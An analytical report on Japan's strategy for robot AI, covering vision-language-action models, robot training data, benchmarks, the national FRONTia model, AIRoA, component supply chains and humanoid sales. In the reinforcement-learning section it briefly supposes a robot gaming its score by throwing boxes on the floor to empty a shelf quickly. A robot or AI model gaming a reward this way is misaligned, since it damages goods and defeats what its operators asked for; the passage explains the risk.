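1. Software cuts the camera images into small patches, and turns each patch and each piece of the instruction into a list of numbers.
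2. A vision-language model combines these lists. Its developers have trained it on pictures and text from the web, so it can connect the word "cup" with the white object on the left.
3. An action part takes the result, adds the current position of the robot's joints and generates a short run of movements, perhaps one second long.
4. A conventional controller turns these movements into motor commands, often hundreds of times a second, and corrects small deviations. The cameras then take new pictures, and the process starts again.

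Google's RT-2, an early VLA from 2023, generated movements much as a chatbot generates text. It divided the range of each movement into 256 sections and picked one section after another, which is slow and can be too coarse for delicate work. π0, a 2024 model from the American company Physical Intelligence, instead generates 50 positions at once, using a method called flow matching. In training, software mixes a recorded movement A with random noise ε to get τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ is between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement.

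On the robot, the network starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in about ten small steps until it has a smooth movement. This helps because there is often more than one good way to pick up a cup. A network that averaged a grasp from the left and one from the right would push the hand into the cup.

In the strategy, officials call VLAs a strong option for now but leave room for designs that better predict how a scene will change.

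### Learning from people, practice and simulation

Developers train most vision-language-action (VLA) models by imitation learning. A person operates a robot by remote control while software records the images, the instruction and the movements. Training then adjusts the model until the movements it outputs are close to the person's.

Skilled operators make few mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from one. If the robot's hand drifts two centimetres off course, it is in a position nobody recorded, and its next movement is likely to be worse. Long tasks therefore fail much more often than short ones. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step task in 60% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in 90%.

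In reinforcement learning, the robot tries a task many times, and the software strengthens the actions that earned higher scores. The robot can learn to recover from its own mistakes and may become faster than its human teacher. But it needs a great many attempts, and someone has to define the score. If the score only rewards emptying a shelf quickly, the robot could learn to throw the boxes on the floor.

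Developers do much of this training in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without damaging equipment. Simulation has worked better for walking than for handling objects, because soft or tangled objects are difficult to simulate. A robot's performance usually drops when it moves to a real workplace, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap. One remedy is to vary the simulation at random, for example by setting a box's friction anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, so that the robot learns movements that work across the whole range. The robot may then grip every box as firmly as the most slippery one requires, which can damage fragile contents.

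The government wants to narrow the gap with better simulators and with full-size copies of workplaces, where developers can adjust a model before a customer sees it. According to an event report by GENIAC (2026), METI's support programme for AI developers, officials also plan to build datasets on friction and touch.

Those measurements would be useful for world models, which predict what will happen next, such as how a stack of plates will move if a robot pulls out the lowest one. A robot can use these predictions to compare several movements before trying one, and developers can use them to generate training videos. Many web videos show falling plates, but they contain no readings of weight or grip, so a model trained only on them can produce a realistic video of something physically impossible.

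### How much data a fleet of robots can record

Robot data falls short of the text and images on the internet by about 100,000 years of recordings, or nearly 900 million hours, according to *ロボット基盤モデルへの取組み*, a set of slides from March by Yukiyasu Domae (2026) of the research institute AIST.

If a company has people operate 100 robots for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, and 60% of that time yields usable recordings, it collects 120,000 usable hours a year, or 1,200 per robot. The rest of the time goes on breaks, repairs and putting objects back. The table applies that rate to some well-known datasets. The figures for the first four, which are all open to other developers, come from *畜産におけるEmbodied AIの活用可能性* (2026), a talk about livestock farming by the AI Robot Association (AIRoA), a Japanese body that builds shared robot data and models.

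| Dataset | Country | Hours | Robots needed to record it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | United States | 350 | Less than 1 |
| RoboMIND 2.0 | China | 1,000 | 1 |
| AgiBot World Beta | China | 3,000 | 2 or 3 |
| AIRoA, release planned for June 2026 | Japan | 5,000 | 4 |
| Training data for π0 (2024) | United States | 10,000 | 8 |
| Training data for GEN-0 (2025) | United States | 270,000 | 225 |

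AIRoA's dataset compares well with open datasets, but companies keep their largest collections private. Generalist, the American start-up behind the GEN-0 model, reported in November 2025 that it was adding 10,000 hours of data a week, twice AIRoA's entire planned release.

The example may be optimistic. AgiBot used about 100 robots for its dataset, so either the company published only a small part of its recordings or real fleets produce far less than 1,200 hours per robot. Hours are also a crude measure, because a hundred hours recorded in a hundred kitchens are more useful for training than a hundred hours at one table.

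However, data on this scale is cheap. If an operator costs 2,500 yen an hour, each usable hour of data costs about 4,200 yen in wages, and 270,000 hours cost about 1.1 billion yen. Buying 225 robots at 5 million yen each would cost about the same. The total is less than 1% of the 387.3 billion yen that METI is giving its main model project this fiscal year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. Japan could therefore afford to match GEN-0's data, as could almost any serious competitor.

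If the 10 million robots planned for 2040 each worked 1,500 hours a year, they would record 15 billion hours of data each year, enough to fill Domae's gap in three weeks. Most of the data would be repetitive, and developers would have to separate good work from bad. But by the time Japan had millions of robots at work, it would hardly need help getting started. The difficult period is the next five years or so, when developers have to pay for most of their data.

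### How well robot models cope with the unfamiliar

Laboratories usually choose their own tasks and robots, so their success rates are hard to compare. Google reported in 2023 that RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, up from 32% for its previous model. In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested a newer model, π0.5, in homes that were not in its training data. The robot could tidy kitchens and bedrooms, though not reliably. After training on data from about 100 other homes, the model did roughly as well as a version trained in the test homes. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to sell the same robot to many customers.

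RoboChallenge offers a fairer comparison because its organisers run different developers' models on the same real robots. In January 2026, Spirit v1.5, from the Chinese company Spirit AI, led the ranking with a success rate of about 50% on 30 table-top tasks, compared with about 43% for π0.5. The developers had trained their models on examples of these tasks, so success rates on unfamiliar tasks would be lower. On this evidence, the best open Chinese models were at least level with the open American ones, although American companies may have had stronger models they did not submit.

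Small changes in conditions can sharply reduce a robot model's success rate. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested models that completed about 95% of the tasks in a popular simulated test, but changed things like the camera angle or the robot's starting position. Success fell below 30% in some of these conditions. The models also tended to ignore the instructions, which suggests that they had memorised the test to some extent. Long tasks were harder still. In the BEHAVIOR contest of December 2025, a set of 50 simulated household tasks, the winning team scored 26%, including credit for partly finished work.

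These results are about a year old, and the leading laboratories will have better models by now. But a robot has to be much more reliable to be useful at work than to give a good demonstration. A robot that picks 60 items an hour and fails at half of them needs help 30 times an hour. If each rescue takes two minutes, it keeps one person busy full time. At a 95% success rate it needs six minutes of help an hour, so one person could look after ten robots. The saving in labour comes close to what the government hopes for only at a success rate of around 99% or above.

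### The national model

Japan's largest effort is FRONTia, a project to build a Japanese foundation model that handles text, images, video and sound, and eventually physical properties. In June 2026, METI's research agency NEDO selected the company Noetra to develop the model and AIST to run a research programme that supplies new ideas.

SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda are Noetra's core members. In its launch statement of 16 July, Noetra said it had 44 investors, including the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, and the AI companies Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. Engineers on loan from the members and AIST make up the core of its staff. Noetra planned to have about 100 engineers and researchers in the first year and would have to train many of them before assigning them to a team.

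| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| By March 2027 | Work begins on a model for Japanese text, logical reasoning and following instructions |
| April 2027 | Construction of the computing centre begins |
| June 2028 | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin processors start work |
| March 2029 | Model for text, images, video and sound that can also produce training data for other models |
| March 2031 | Model that also handles space and physical properties |

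The computing centre opens only nine months before the March 2029 goal. Until it opens, Noetra will rent computing power from providers based in Japan. Nvidia releases new processors about once a year, so those in the centre will probably not be its newest when they start running.

FRONTia will not directly produce a model that moves a robot. Its output corresponds to the first two steps in the cup example, and other developers have to add the action part. METI's plan for evaluating the project, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), sets the fairly modest first aim of matching the open models that Japanese companies already use. That is sensible for a new team, but robot companies will have little technical reason to switch for the first year or two.

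It will be difficult to tell from METI's own measures whether the project is succeeding. The ministry expects at least one new model a year and, by fiscal 2028, 60 papers at major conferences. By fiscal 2030, it wants 80% of the companies that work on physical AI and receive a certain level of state support to use the national model or training data from it. METI could reach that 80% by requiring companies to use the model in order to receive support. A better measure would be how many unsubsidized companies choose it over a free foreign model.

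NEDO admits in its basic plan, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, that no settled test exists for this kind of model. Each year, NEDO will review the performance goals and outside experts will decide whether the project should continue. This is a good safeguard if the experts are willing to stop the project, though its 44 corporate backers would make that difficult.

### AIRoA's open model and GENIAC's subsidies

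AIRoA's project is much closer to a working robot. The association has a NEDO contract that runs from fiscal 2025 until fiscal 2029, and it is due to release the beta version of an open-source robot foundation model around June 2027. Tetsuya Ogata, a roboticist at Waseda University, chairs the association. METI's January slides listed 18 full members, including Toyota, Nissan, Denso and Hitachi. Yutaka Matsuo, who warned the growth council against repeating old failures, is on the board.

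AIRoA built its first dataset with Toyota's HSR, a small one-armed robot on wheels. Operators recorded 68 long tasks in various real settings, each task involving about five to ten different skills. Using a single robot keeps the data consistent, but recordings from one arm are only partly useful for a humanoid with two. AIRoA plans to add other robots later.

To keep its data growing, the association also requires companies that use its data or model to give back more than a set amount of data from their own robots. AIRoA uses this data to train the next version of the model for everyone, and each company can keep the specialised model it builds on top. If ten companies each return 2,000 hours a year, AIRoA adds 20,000 hours without paying any operators. But a company with valuable recordings may prefer a foreign open model with no such requirement, which would leave AIRoA with data from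 members whose recordings are less valuable.

GENIAC has supported Japanese AI developers since February 2024, mainly by helping them pay for computing power. A newer category for robot models also pays for robots and staff. Large companies get half of their costs covered and smaller ones two thirds, so a start-up with a 300 million yen project pays 100 million yen itself. The programme also funds data collection and methods for making industrial data suitable for AI. Funding many teams spreads the risk, which seems wise when nobody knows which type of model will succeed.

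In theory, the three efforts build on one another. Noetra supplies the general model, AIRoA adds movement, and companies with GENIAC support adapt the result to warehouses or care homes. But AIRoA's beta is due almost two years before Noetra's model for images and video, and officials promise a robot model based on the national one only "as early as possible". The first Japanese robot model will therefore probably need a different base, quite possibly a foreign one. If it works well, its users may see no reason to change the base later.

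### What Japanese workplaces can contribute

The web doesn't have nearly as much data on robot movements as it has text, so officials expect companies with real workplaces to have data that computing power can't replace. In the strategy, they also describe Japan's skill in integration as tacit knowledge that other countries can't easily copy.

Some evidence supports this view. Domae's team adapted an existing robot model with 1,100 recorded examples, about six hours' worth, and built a system that follows instructions in ordinary language. If so little data is enough, a company that knows what to record has an advantage. The poor results in *LIBERO-Plus* also support this view. As long as moving a camera can ruin a model's performance, someone has to fit each robot to its workplace, and Japanese engineers are good at that.

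Both findings also count against Japan. An American company, too, can record six hours of data in a Japanese warehouse with the owner's permission. More robust models will need less integration work, so Japan's skill in integration is most useful while the models are still poor and few customers want them.

Much of Japan's existing data is poorly suited to training vision-language-action models (VLAs). A welding arm that repeats one movement a thousand times a day produces a thousand nearly identical records, often without images and rarely with an instruction. These records may help predict when a gearbox will fail, but a VLA can learn very little from them about picking up an unfamiliar object. Records of force, wear and product quality could be more valuable because they are harder to find elsewhere, though today's VLAs make little use of them.

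Officials concede in the strategy that most workplace data is not ready for AI. Companies store it in different formats and at different levels of detail, and someone has to label it, remove errors, match the timing, settle the rights and anonymise people in the videos. A timing error alone can spoil a recording. If a camera's clock runs half a second behind a robot arm's, and the arm is moving at 30 centimetres a second, each image shows the arm 15 centimetres from its logged position, and the model learns to close the gripper in the wrong place.

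### Who may use the data

Japanese law doesn't treat data as property the way it does machines, so the right to use it depends mostly on contracts. A robot maker usually has no automatic right to recordings from a customer's factory, and the customer may reasonably fear that a model trained on them will help a competitor. Even if Japan as a whole has excellent workplace data, each Japanese developer may be able to use only a small part of it.

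Noetra has this problem among its own investors, because Fanuc and Yaskawa compete for the same customers. As Asia Times noted, Noetra has to combine industrial data without giving away its members' trade secrets. The government's answer is data spaces, in which each company keeps its data and controls who uses it and for what. These can make sharing safer, but companies still need a reason to share, which might be payment or early access to a better model.

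Most of the 42 investors Noetra names are manufacturers, technology companies or financial firms. None is mainly a care provider, although the insurer Nippon Life owns a large one, Nichii. For the national model to be useful in care, shops and restaurants, Noetra will need data from thousands of small businesses that have no stake in the company and often have no IT staff.

The plan to keep data secure also conflicts with the goal of attracting many users. NEDO's summary of the winning proposal, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, includes a commitment to release the trained weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) within Japan during the project. AIRoA's model will be open source, so Chinese and American companies can use it too. That helps attract users and set standards, but it also makes any advantage from the model's Japanese data available to everyone.

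### Can rivals collect their own data?

The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Japan’s manufacturing sector and the race for physical AI* is the most useful critique of the government's argument. In it, Makoto Shiono argues that value is moving from hardware to AI models, and that Japan is short of the computing power, risk capital and researchers to build them. He is uncertain whether Japan's manufacturing data offers a meaningful advantage.

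Shiono's best example is self-driving cars. Japan has some of the world's largest car makers, with decades of engineering data. But the car Nissan demonstrated in central Tokyo in 2025, which used a single AI model from camera to steering, relied on technology from the British company Wayve. Chinese developers, meanwhile, had gathered driving data on a large scale. Tasks and workplaces vary much more for robots than for cars, which leaves more room for specialists. Still, the car example shows that a strong industry can have the machines and the customers and yet buy the AI model from abroad.

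China also has more factories that can supply training data. According to the International Federation of Robotics, it installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 44,500 in Japan. Chinese manufacturers can record the same kinds of work as Japanese ones, and probably more of it. Japan's data may be better, for instance in its records of why a part failed inspection, but nobody has published a test in which a model trained on Japanese data outperforms one trained without it.

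The government replies that some data exists only in Japan. At the FRONTia workshop in July, METI's Toshikazu Okuya said a key strength of the project was data from Japanese workplaces that developers can obtain and use only there. METI's minister, Ryosei Akazawa, gave elderly care, disaster response, factories and decommissioning the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

The four kinds of data differ a lot in value. Data from Fukushima is unique, but few customers need a robot for a wrecked reactor. Care data looks more promising, because Japan has so many old people and other countries will need similar robots later. But Japan will have a lead only if care homes start recording soon, and most don't yet have robots that can help a resident out of bed. Factory data is plentiful, but China can match it more easily than the other kinds.

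Shiono sees two main options for Japanese companies, which are to concentrate on hardware or to adapt other people's models with their own data and sell the software for particular uses. He expects Japanese makers of factory arms to keep their advantage for now, because fast and precise repetition will still matter, and suggests using AI to make those arms easier to program. Selling such arms would be a good business, but it would contribute little to the 30% target, which concerns multi-purpose robots.

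### Independence from foreign models

A national model could be worth having even if it is only second best. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, has argued that a foreign government could stop a factory by restricting access to the AI model that runs its production line. In an interview reported in The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*, he described the project as the country's last chance to matter in the next wave of AI.

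The risk is real for models that companies use over the internet but much smaller for open models, since a company that has downloaded the weights can keep running them whatever happens abroad. It would lose future versions, which is a serious problem in a fast-moving field but would not immediately stop production.

The project also replaces dependence on rented foreign models with dependence on Nvidia, whose technology will run Noetra's computing centre. IDC's *A Sovereignty Built on Dependence* (2026) makes this point in its title. Relying on Nvidia is safer than renting a model, because processors already in Japan will keep working if relations with the United States worsen. But Noetra would need new processors to keep up, and the United States can restrict their export.

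Japanese companies plan to work on Nvidia's models as well as the national one. Evertiq's *Nvidia partners with Japan firms to advance physical AI* (2026) lists ten, including Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki, Sony, SoftBank and AIRoA itself, that intend to join Nvidia's Cosmos Coalition to help build open physical AI models. Most of them have also invested in Noetra. Nvidia describes its open models as a way to advance American technological leadership. It makes sense for a robot maker to support both efforts and use whichever model works better. But Japanese robots could then reach the government's 30% target while running American software, which would send part of the profit abroad.

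AIRoA's beta in June 2027 will allow the first direct test of the data argument. Developers could compare it with the best open American and Chinese models on the same robots, in shops and warehouses that none of the models has trained on, and give each model the same six hours of local recordings. If the Japanese model performs best in Japanese workplaces, it would also need to be tested abroad, for example in a warehouse in Ohio or Bavaria, because most of the 20 trillion yen would have to come from foreign customers.

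## Japanese robot makers and their Chinese and American rivals

Chinese companies sell nearly all of the world's humanoid robots. Japanese companies barely appear in the sales rankings, although several are leading suppliers of parts for these robots. Japan could build more robots of its own or sell parts to foreign robot makers, but only finished robots would clearly count towards the 30% target.

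### What is inside a robot

Much of a robot's mechanical cost is in its joints, most of which combine an electric motor with a speed reducer. If a motor makes 3,000 turns a minute with a torque of 0.5 newton-metres, a 100-to-1 reducer slows the joint to 30 turns a minute and raises the torque to 50 newton-metres, before losses. An elbow with that torque can hold about 17 kilograms at the end of a 30-centimetre forearm, less the weight of the forearm.

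| Part | Leading makers | Japan's position | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | Nidec and Yaskawa (Japan), Maxon (Switzerland), many Chinese firms | Strong in precise motors | Under pressure from Chinese makers |
| Speed reducers | Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) | All sales of one precision class in 2024, 66% of another | Under pressure from Chinese makers |
| Camera sensors | Sony (Japan), Samsung (South Korea) | About half of world sales by value | Cameras down by about half in four years in some cases |
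| Lidar (laser distance sensors) | Hesai and RoboSense (China) | Small | As for cameras |
| Hands | No clear leader | Still open | High |
| Battery cells | CATL and BYD (China) | Panasonic has under 5% of the electric-car market | Down 97% from the 1990s to 2018 |
| Main computer | Nvidia (United States) | Small, though Renesas is a large maker of simpler control chips | $3,499 for Nvidia's 2025 developer kit |

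The reducer shares come from NEDO's survey. The strategy lists motors, reducers and sensors as key parts that Japan must be able to make, but gives no Japanese share for any of them. METI's January slides report price falls only for sensors and batteries, which became cheap because car makers bought them in huge numbers for electric and self-driving cars.

Japan's lead in reducers may matter less in humanoids than in factory arms. The most precise type has a thin, flexible steel ring whose teeth mesh with almost no play, so a welding arm can return to the same point within a few hundredths of a millimetre. A robot that tracks its hand with a camera can correct small errors as it moves, and legs need gears that survive hard landings. Many makers of legged robots therefore use planetary gears, which are cheaper and easier to make.

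Price also limits the choice of parts. Unitree's R1 humanoid has 26 joints and cost $5,900 in METI's January comparison. Even if the rest of the robot had cost nothing, that would leave about $227, or 34,000 yen, for each joint. A Japanese precision reducer alone can cost that much.

Robot hands look like a better opportunity. According to the March roadmap, engineers still choose or build a different hand for each object and job and fit it to the arm. A hand with separately moving fingers needs a dozen or more tiny motors and gears that can withstand repeated knocks. Japanese companies have long experience with small, precise parts, and no foreign company has yet set the standard for robot hands.

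Catching up in computers will be much harder. The strategy promises Japanese engineers cheap access to chip-design tools so that they can make test chips for robots more easily. This should help with the small chips that control joints, but robot developers write much of their AI software for Nvidia's processors and would have to adapt it to run on a Japanese one.

### Magnets and joints from China

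The motors contain strong permanent magnets, usually made of neodymium, iron and boron. Makers often add a little dysprosium or terbium so that the magnets keep their strength when the motor gets hot. China makes around nine tenths of the world's supply of these magnets and refines nearly all of the dysprosium and terbium. Shin-Etsu Chemical, TDK and Proterial make magnets in Japan, but Japanese industry still buys much of its rare-earth material from China.

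In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Elon Musk said later that month that the rule was affecting production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Japan has known about this risk since 2010, when Chinese shipments stopped during a territorial dispute. Japan has since financed the Australian miner Lynas as another supplier, which has reduced but not ended its dependence on China.

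The robots would need a fairly small quantity of magnets. If each contained two kilograms, the 2.8 million robots that Japanese customers might buy in 2040 would need 5,600 tonnes, a few per cent of what the world makes now. Japan could stockpile that much or pay extra for material from elsewhere. But a maker that has done neither could lose months of production for lack of a part that accounts for little of the robot's price.

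China is extending its export controls from materials to finished parts. From 29 December 2026 it will require export licences for large legged robots, robot joints and robot software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). This will hurt foreign robot makers that rely on Chinese joints, but gives them a reason to look for Japanese suppliers. At a March meeting of METI's expert panel, panel member Kawaharazuka had already supported making motors, reducers, sensors and lidar in Japan because foreign supplies could stop.

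Replacing Chinese parts would be expensive. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the materials for a version of Tesla's Optimus cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and about $131,000 without them. Japanese parts makers could charge well above Chinese prices and still save a customer money, but only if that customer has to avoid Chinese suppliers.

### How many humanoids companies sell

Humanoids are only one kind of multi-purpose robot, but they are the kind that market researchers count most closely. Their counts for the first half of 2026 differ a good deal:

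| Counted by | World shipments | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | 9,700 | Over 7,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | – |
| A Chinese industry alliance | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone | – | – |

The figures come from GDN Online (2026), Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Many are based on the companies' own reports. IDC has a higher world total than Counterpoint but a lower figure for AgiBot, so the two firms probably define "humanoid" or "shipment" differently.

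The estimates agree that Chinese makers are ahead. Smart Analytics Global put their share of humanoid robot shipments at more than 97% over six months, leaving fewer than 600 robots for all Japanese, American, European and Korean companies combined. In the third quarter the whole industry shipped over 16,000, about as many as Counterpoint's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports for all of 2025. The five largest makers, all Chinese, accounted for 85% of that quarter's shipments.

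NEDO's finding that Japanese companies had 85% of humanoid sales in 2024 is badly out of date. According to Unitree's prospectus, as reported by Modern Robotics & A.I., customers bought 5,215 of its humanoids in 2025 and paid roughly 166,400 yuan for each on average. At 22 yen to the yuan, those sales total 19 billion yen, more than nine times NEDO's figure for the entire world market in 2024. Even if Japanese sales had doubled to 3.4 billion yen and Unitree had been the only competitor, Japan's share would have been only 15%.

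The Chinese humanoid makers are still small by revenue, though. AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan, according to the Chinese state media report *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026). At that rate it would take in about 88 billion yen a year, less than a tenth of what Japanese factories earned from robots in 2025.

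### What the humanoids do and what they cost

Most humanoid robots don't yet replace workers. In the first half of 2026, over 60% of the shipments Counterpoint counted went to entertainment, research and recording training data, and another 19% went to service jobs such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, about 4,000 robots in total. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) attributes the third quarter's growth in shipments mainly to shops, theme parks and public places.

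Japanese companies still have some room, because nobody yet dominates the market for humanoids that do useful work in care homes or small factories. But Chinese makers are learning to mass-produce robots while their customers still tolerate mistakes. For example, a robot that falls over while dancing can get up and try again, and its maker learns which joint failed. AgiBot had built 20,000 robots by September 2026 and says more than 1,000 work in Chinese factories.

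Unitree's list prices, before tax and shipping, start at $4,900 for the R1 Air, a basic version of the R1. Its G1 costs $13,500 and its larger H2 costs $29,900. Unitree's average price in 2025 was 166,400 yuan, or roughly $25,000, so buyers often choose something better equipped than the advertised model. UBTech, which makes full-size robots for car and electronics factories, received about 640,000 yuan per robot sold in the first half of 2026, including services. A Japanese maker of factory humanoids would therefore compete with robots at around 14 million yen and with the R1 at under 1 million yen.

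The Chinese maker Unitree is profitable despite its low prices. It made a net profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, a margin of 21%. It also sells robot dogs, so its margin on humanoids alone may be higher or lower.

American companies plan to make far more humanoids than they now sell. Figure, Agility and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). Musk had hoped Tesla would build at least 5,000 that year. In January 2026 Tesla announced that it would turn car production lines in California into an Optimus factory, with a long-term goal of a million robots a year. Figure designed its first production line for up to 12,000 a year. Tesla knows how to mass-produce complicated machines, so Japanese makers can't ignore these plans, but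 neither Tesla nor Figure has come close to Chinese volumes.

### The Japanese makers

Japan's large robot-arm makers are doing well. Orders for Japanese robots rose 25.7% to 1.05 trillion yen in 2025, according to JARA's *2025 年度 事業報告書* (2026), and the association expected demand from AI data centres and chip factories to bring further growth in 2026. Strong demand gives these companies less reason to put their best engineers on an uncertain new product.

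Fanuc, which had built its millionth robot by 2023, is adding AI to its robot arms but does not sell a humanoid robot. At Tokyo's International Robot Exhibition in December 2025, it showed arms that respond to spoken instructions. It also released software that lets outside developers control its arms through ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source robot tools. These arms may become much easier to use, but most are bolted to the floor, so it is doubtful that they would count toward the 30% target.

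Yaskawa has gone somewhat further. Since late 2023 it has sold Motoman Next, a series of arms that use an Nvidia processor to plan some of their own movements. Its subsidiary Tokyo Robotics is developing a robot that maintains other robots by wiping away oil and replacing parts, according to News On Japan's *Mujin Leads Push Into Physical AI*. Maintenance is a sensible first job for a multi-purpose robot because Yaskawa knows the machines and its existing customers need the service.

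Kawasaki Heavy Industries has worked on Kaleido, a full-size humanoid, for about ten years and regularly shows new versions at exhibitions. It has not sold Kaleido to companies in large numbers.

Mujin makes controllers and software for robot arms built by several other companies, mainly for use in warehouses. Its controller combines camera images with a digital model of the arm and its surroundings to calculate a path, so nobody has to program each movement. Mujin is probably Japan's most successful robot start-up, but a count of multi-purpose robots would barely include its software.

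Telexistence builds robots that restock drinks in convenience stores and has placed them in about 300 shops. When a robot drops a bottle or can't find the right place, a remote operator takes over. The company is also developing a humanoid with Seven-Eleven, which hopes to introduce it in 2029. Seven-Eleven has thousands of similar shops, so it could become the large repeat customer that the government is looking for.

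Highlanders, a three-year-old company in Saitama, north of Tokyo, is one of the few aiming to mass-produce a Japanese humanoid robot. Its president, Hiroya Masuoka, says nearly all of the robot's parts come from within half an hour's drive of the factory. News On Japan's *Can Japan Revive Its Manufacturing Dominance with Physical AI?* reports that Mitsubishi Motors joined the effort in July 2026. A car maker can contribute buyers, production engineers and a repair network, which a small company lacks. News On Japan gives no sales figures or production dates for the robot.

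The same report describes a humanoid contest in Tokyo that month where most of the robots were Chinese. One team had taught its robot to clear snow with tools made for people. Japanese engineers who train on a Unitree robot may well recommend the same brand when an employer asks what to buy.

Japan also had a long head start. Waseda University built an early full-size humanoid in 1973, and Honda presented its walking robot Asimo in 2000 but never put it on general sale. Atsuo Takanishi, who leads humanoid research at Waseda, told the broadcaster TBS that Japan may have tended to stop a step or two short of practical use.

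### METI's comparison from January 2026

METI's January slides blame part of the gap on money:

| Company | Valuation | Funding round | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure (United States) | About 5.9 trillion yen | Over 150 billion yen, September 2025 | – |
| Unitree (China) | About 250 billion yen | 20 to 25 billion yen, June 2025 | – |
| Mujin (Japan) | – | 36.4 billion yen, December 2025 | 59.6 billion yen |
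| Telexistence (Japan) | – | About 23 billion yen, July 2023 | Over 27.5 billion yen |

Figure raised over 150 billion yen in a single round, about 2.5 times the 59.6 billion yen Mujin has raised in its lifetime. Figure's 5.9 trillion yen valuation is about a hundred times Mujin's total, but the two are not comparable because a valuation is investors' estimate of a company's worth, not money it has received. METI also lists Tesla's 2024 spending of 4.5 billion dollars on research and 11.3 billion on plant and equipment, most of it unrelated to robots.

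Funding explains Unitree's success least well. Unitree raised about as much in its June 2025 round as Telexistence had two years earlier, yet it sold over 5,000 humanoids in 2025. Chinese start-ups also have parts suppliers close by, many local rivals and a government that finds them customers. Wang Yuqing, Unitree's head of global business, told TBS that officials had matched robot developers with companies that would use the robots. Japan's strategy proposes something similar. Such matching may have mattered more to Unitree than the size of its early funding.

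The snapshot also quickly became outdated. Unitree listed in Shanghai on 19 August 2026 at 150.80 yuan a share. The price reached 1,100 yuan on the first day, dropped to about 405 in October and stood at 746 on 1 December. Investment in China's humanoid industry fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October, and the research firm GGII expects at least 15% of the country's more than 200 makers to fail or be acquired within three years. This is unlikely to give Japanese companies much relief, because even October's total was worth about 190 billion yen, three times the total Mujin has ever raised.

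### From built-together robots to modules

In the strategy, officials say Japan fell behind in service robots because the home market outside factories was too small and Japanese makers adapted poorly to changes in how the industry builds robots. Makers used to develop the software and hardware together for one use. Increasingly, developers combine separate modules, such as an arm, a camera, a hand and a navigation program, through standard connections, so they can replace one module without redesigning the rest.

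The old method suited the Japanese arm makers' best customers. Suppose it takes 50 million yen of engineering to fit a robot to a new job. A car maker that buys 500 identical robots pays 100,000 yen per robot for that engineering, while a restaurant chain that buys ten pays 5 million. The arm makers earned good money from car makers and had little reason to redesign their products for restaurants. They also benefited when customers who had learned one company's programming language didn't want to learn another.

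The government now wants standard connections, data formats and safety arguments. It hopes some companies will only design robots, while contract manufacturers build them and systems integrators install them. METI also plans a service that tests open-source robot software and identifies the reliable versions, because factories can't risk software that crashes mid-shift. Yasuhiko Hashimoto, the president of Kawasaki Heavy Industries, told METI's expert panel in February that a common platform of modular functions, trained on the skills of Japanese workers, would be key to competitiveness.

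Yet the leading humanoid makers seem to be integrating hardware and software themselves. Fujitsu's *フィジカルAIの台頭* (2026) presents four top American companies as examples of this. Counterpoint expects the winners to control the whole cycle of developing models, deploying robots and collecting data. Tesla and Unitree design many of their own joints. This makes sense while the technology is immature, because walking software has to account for exactly how a knee bends under load, and no standard yet describes that.

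Japan could adopt modules too late for service robots and too early for humanoids. The strategy allows for this by promoting the modular model alongside integrated makers. Modules are likely to work sooner for wheeled robots with arms, whose parts are more settled than those of humanoids. But standard connections would let customers replace a Japanese arm with a cheaper Chinese one, and the Institute of Geoeconomics warns that Chinese makers are improving their hardware quickly and pushing down prices.

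### Whole robots or parts for everyone

Selling parts looks safer than selling complete robots. A reducer maker can profit whether AgiBot, Tesla or Highlanders leads the market, and it doesn't need a foundation model or an overseas repair network. Something similar happened with smartphones, when Japanese phone makers lost nearly all of their foreign customers while Sony and Murata became important suppliers to Apple and other brands.

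Parts alone, however, would almost certainly not bring in the 20 trillion yen Japan is targeting. If materials make up half the price of a robot, a world market of 60 trillion yen would include 30 trillion yen of parts, and Japan would need to supply two thirds of them. JPMorgan estimates that reducers and precision screws account for about a third of a humanoid's materials cost, which would make them worth about 10 trillion yen. If Japanese companies won 70% of that, their sales would be about 7 trillion yen. This would be about 100 times the 70 billion yen in sales of the two classes of reducer in NEDO's survey, but only about a third of the target.

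Sales of Japanese parts and materials to foreign robot makers, however large they were, would not ordinarily count towards Japan's share of robot sales. The price of an AgiBot humanoid includes the Japanese gearbox inside it, so the gearbox would add to China's share.

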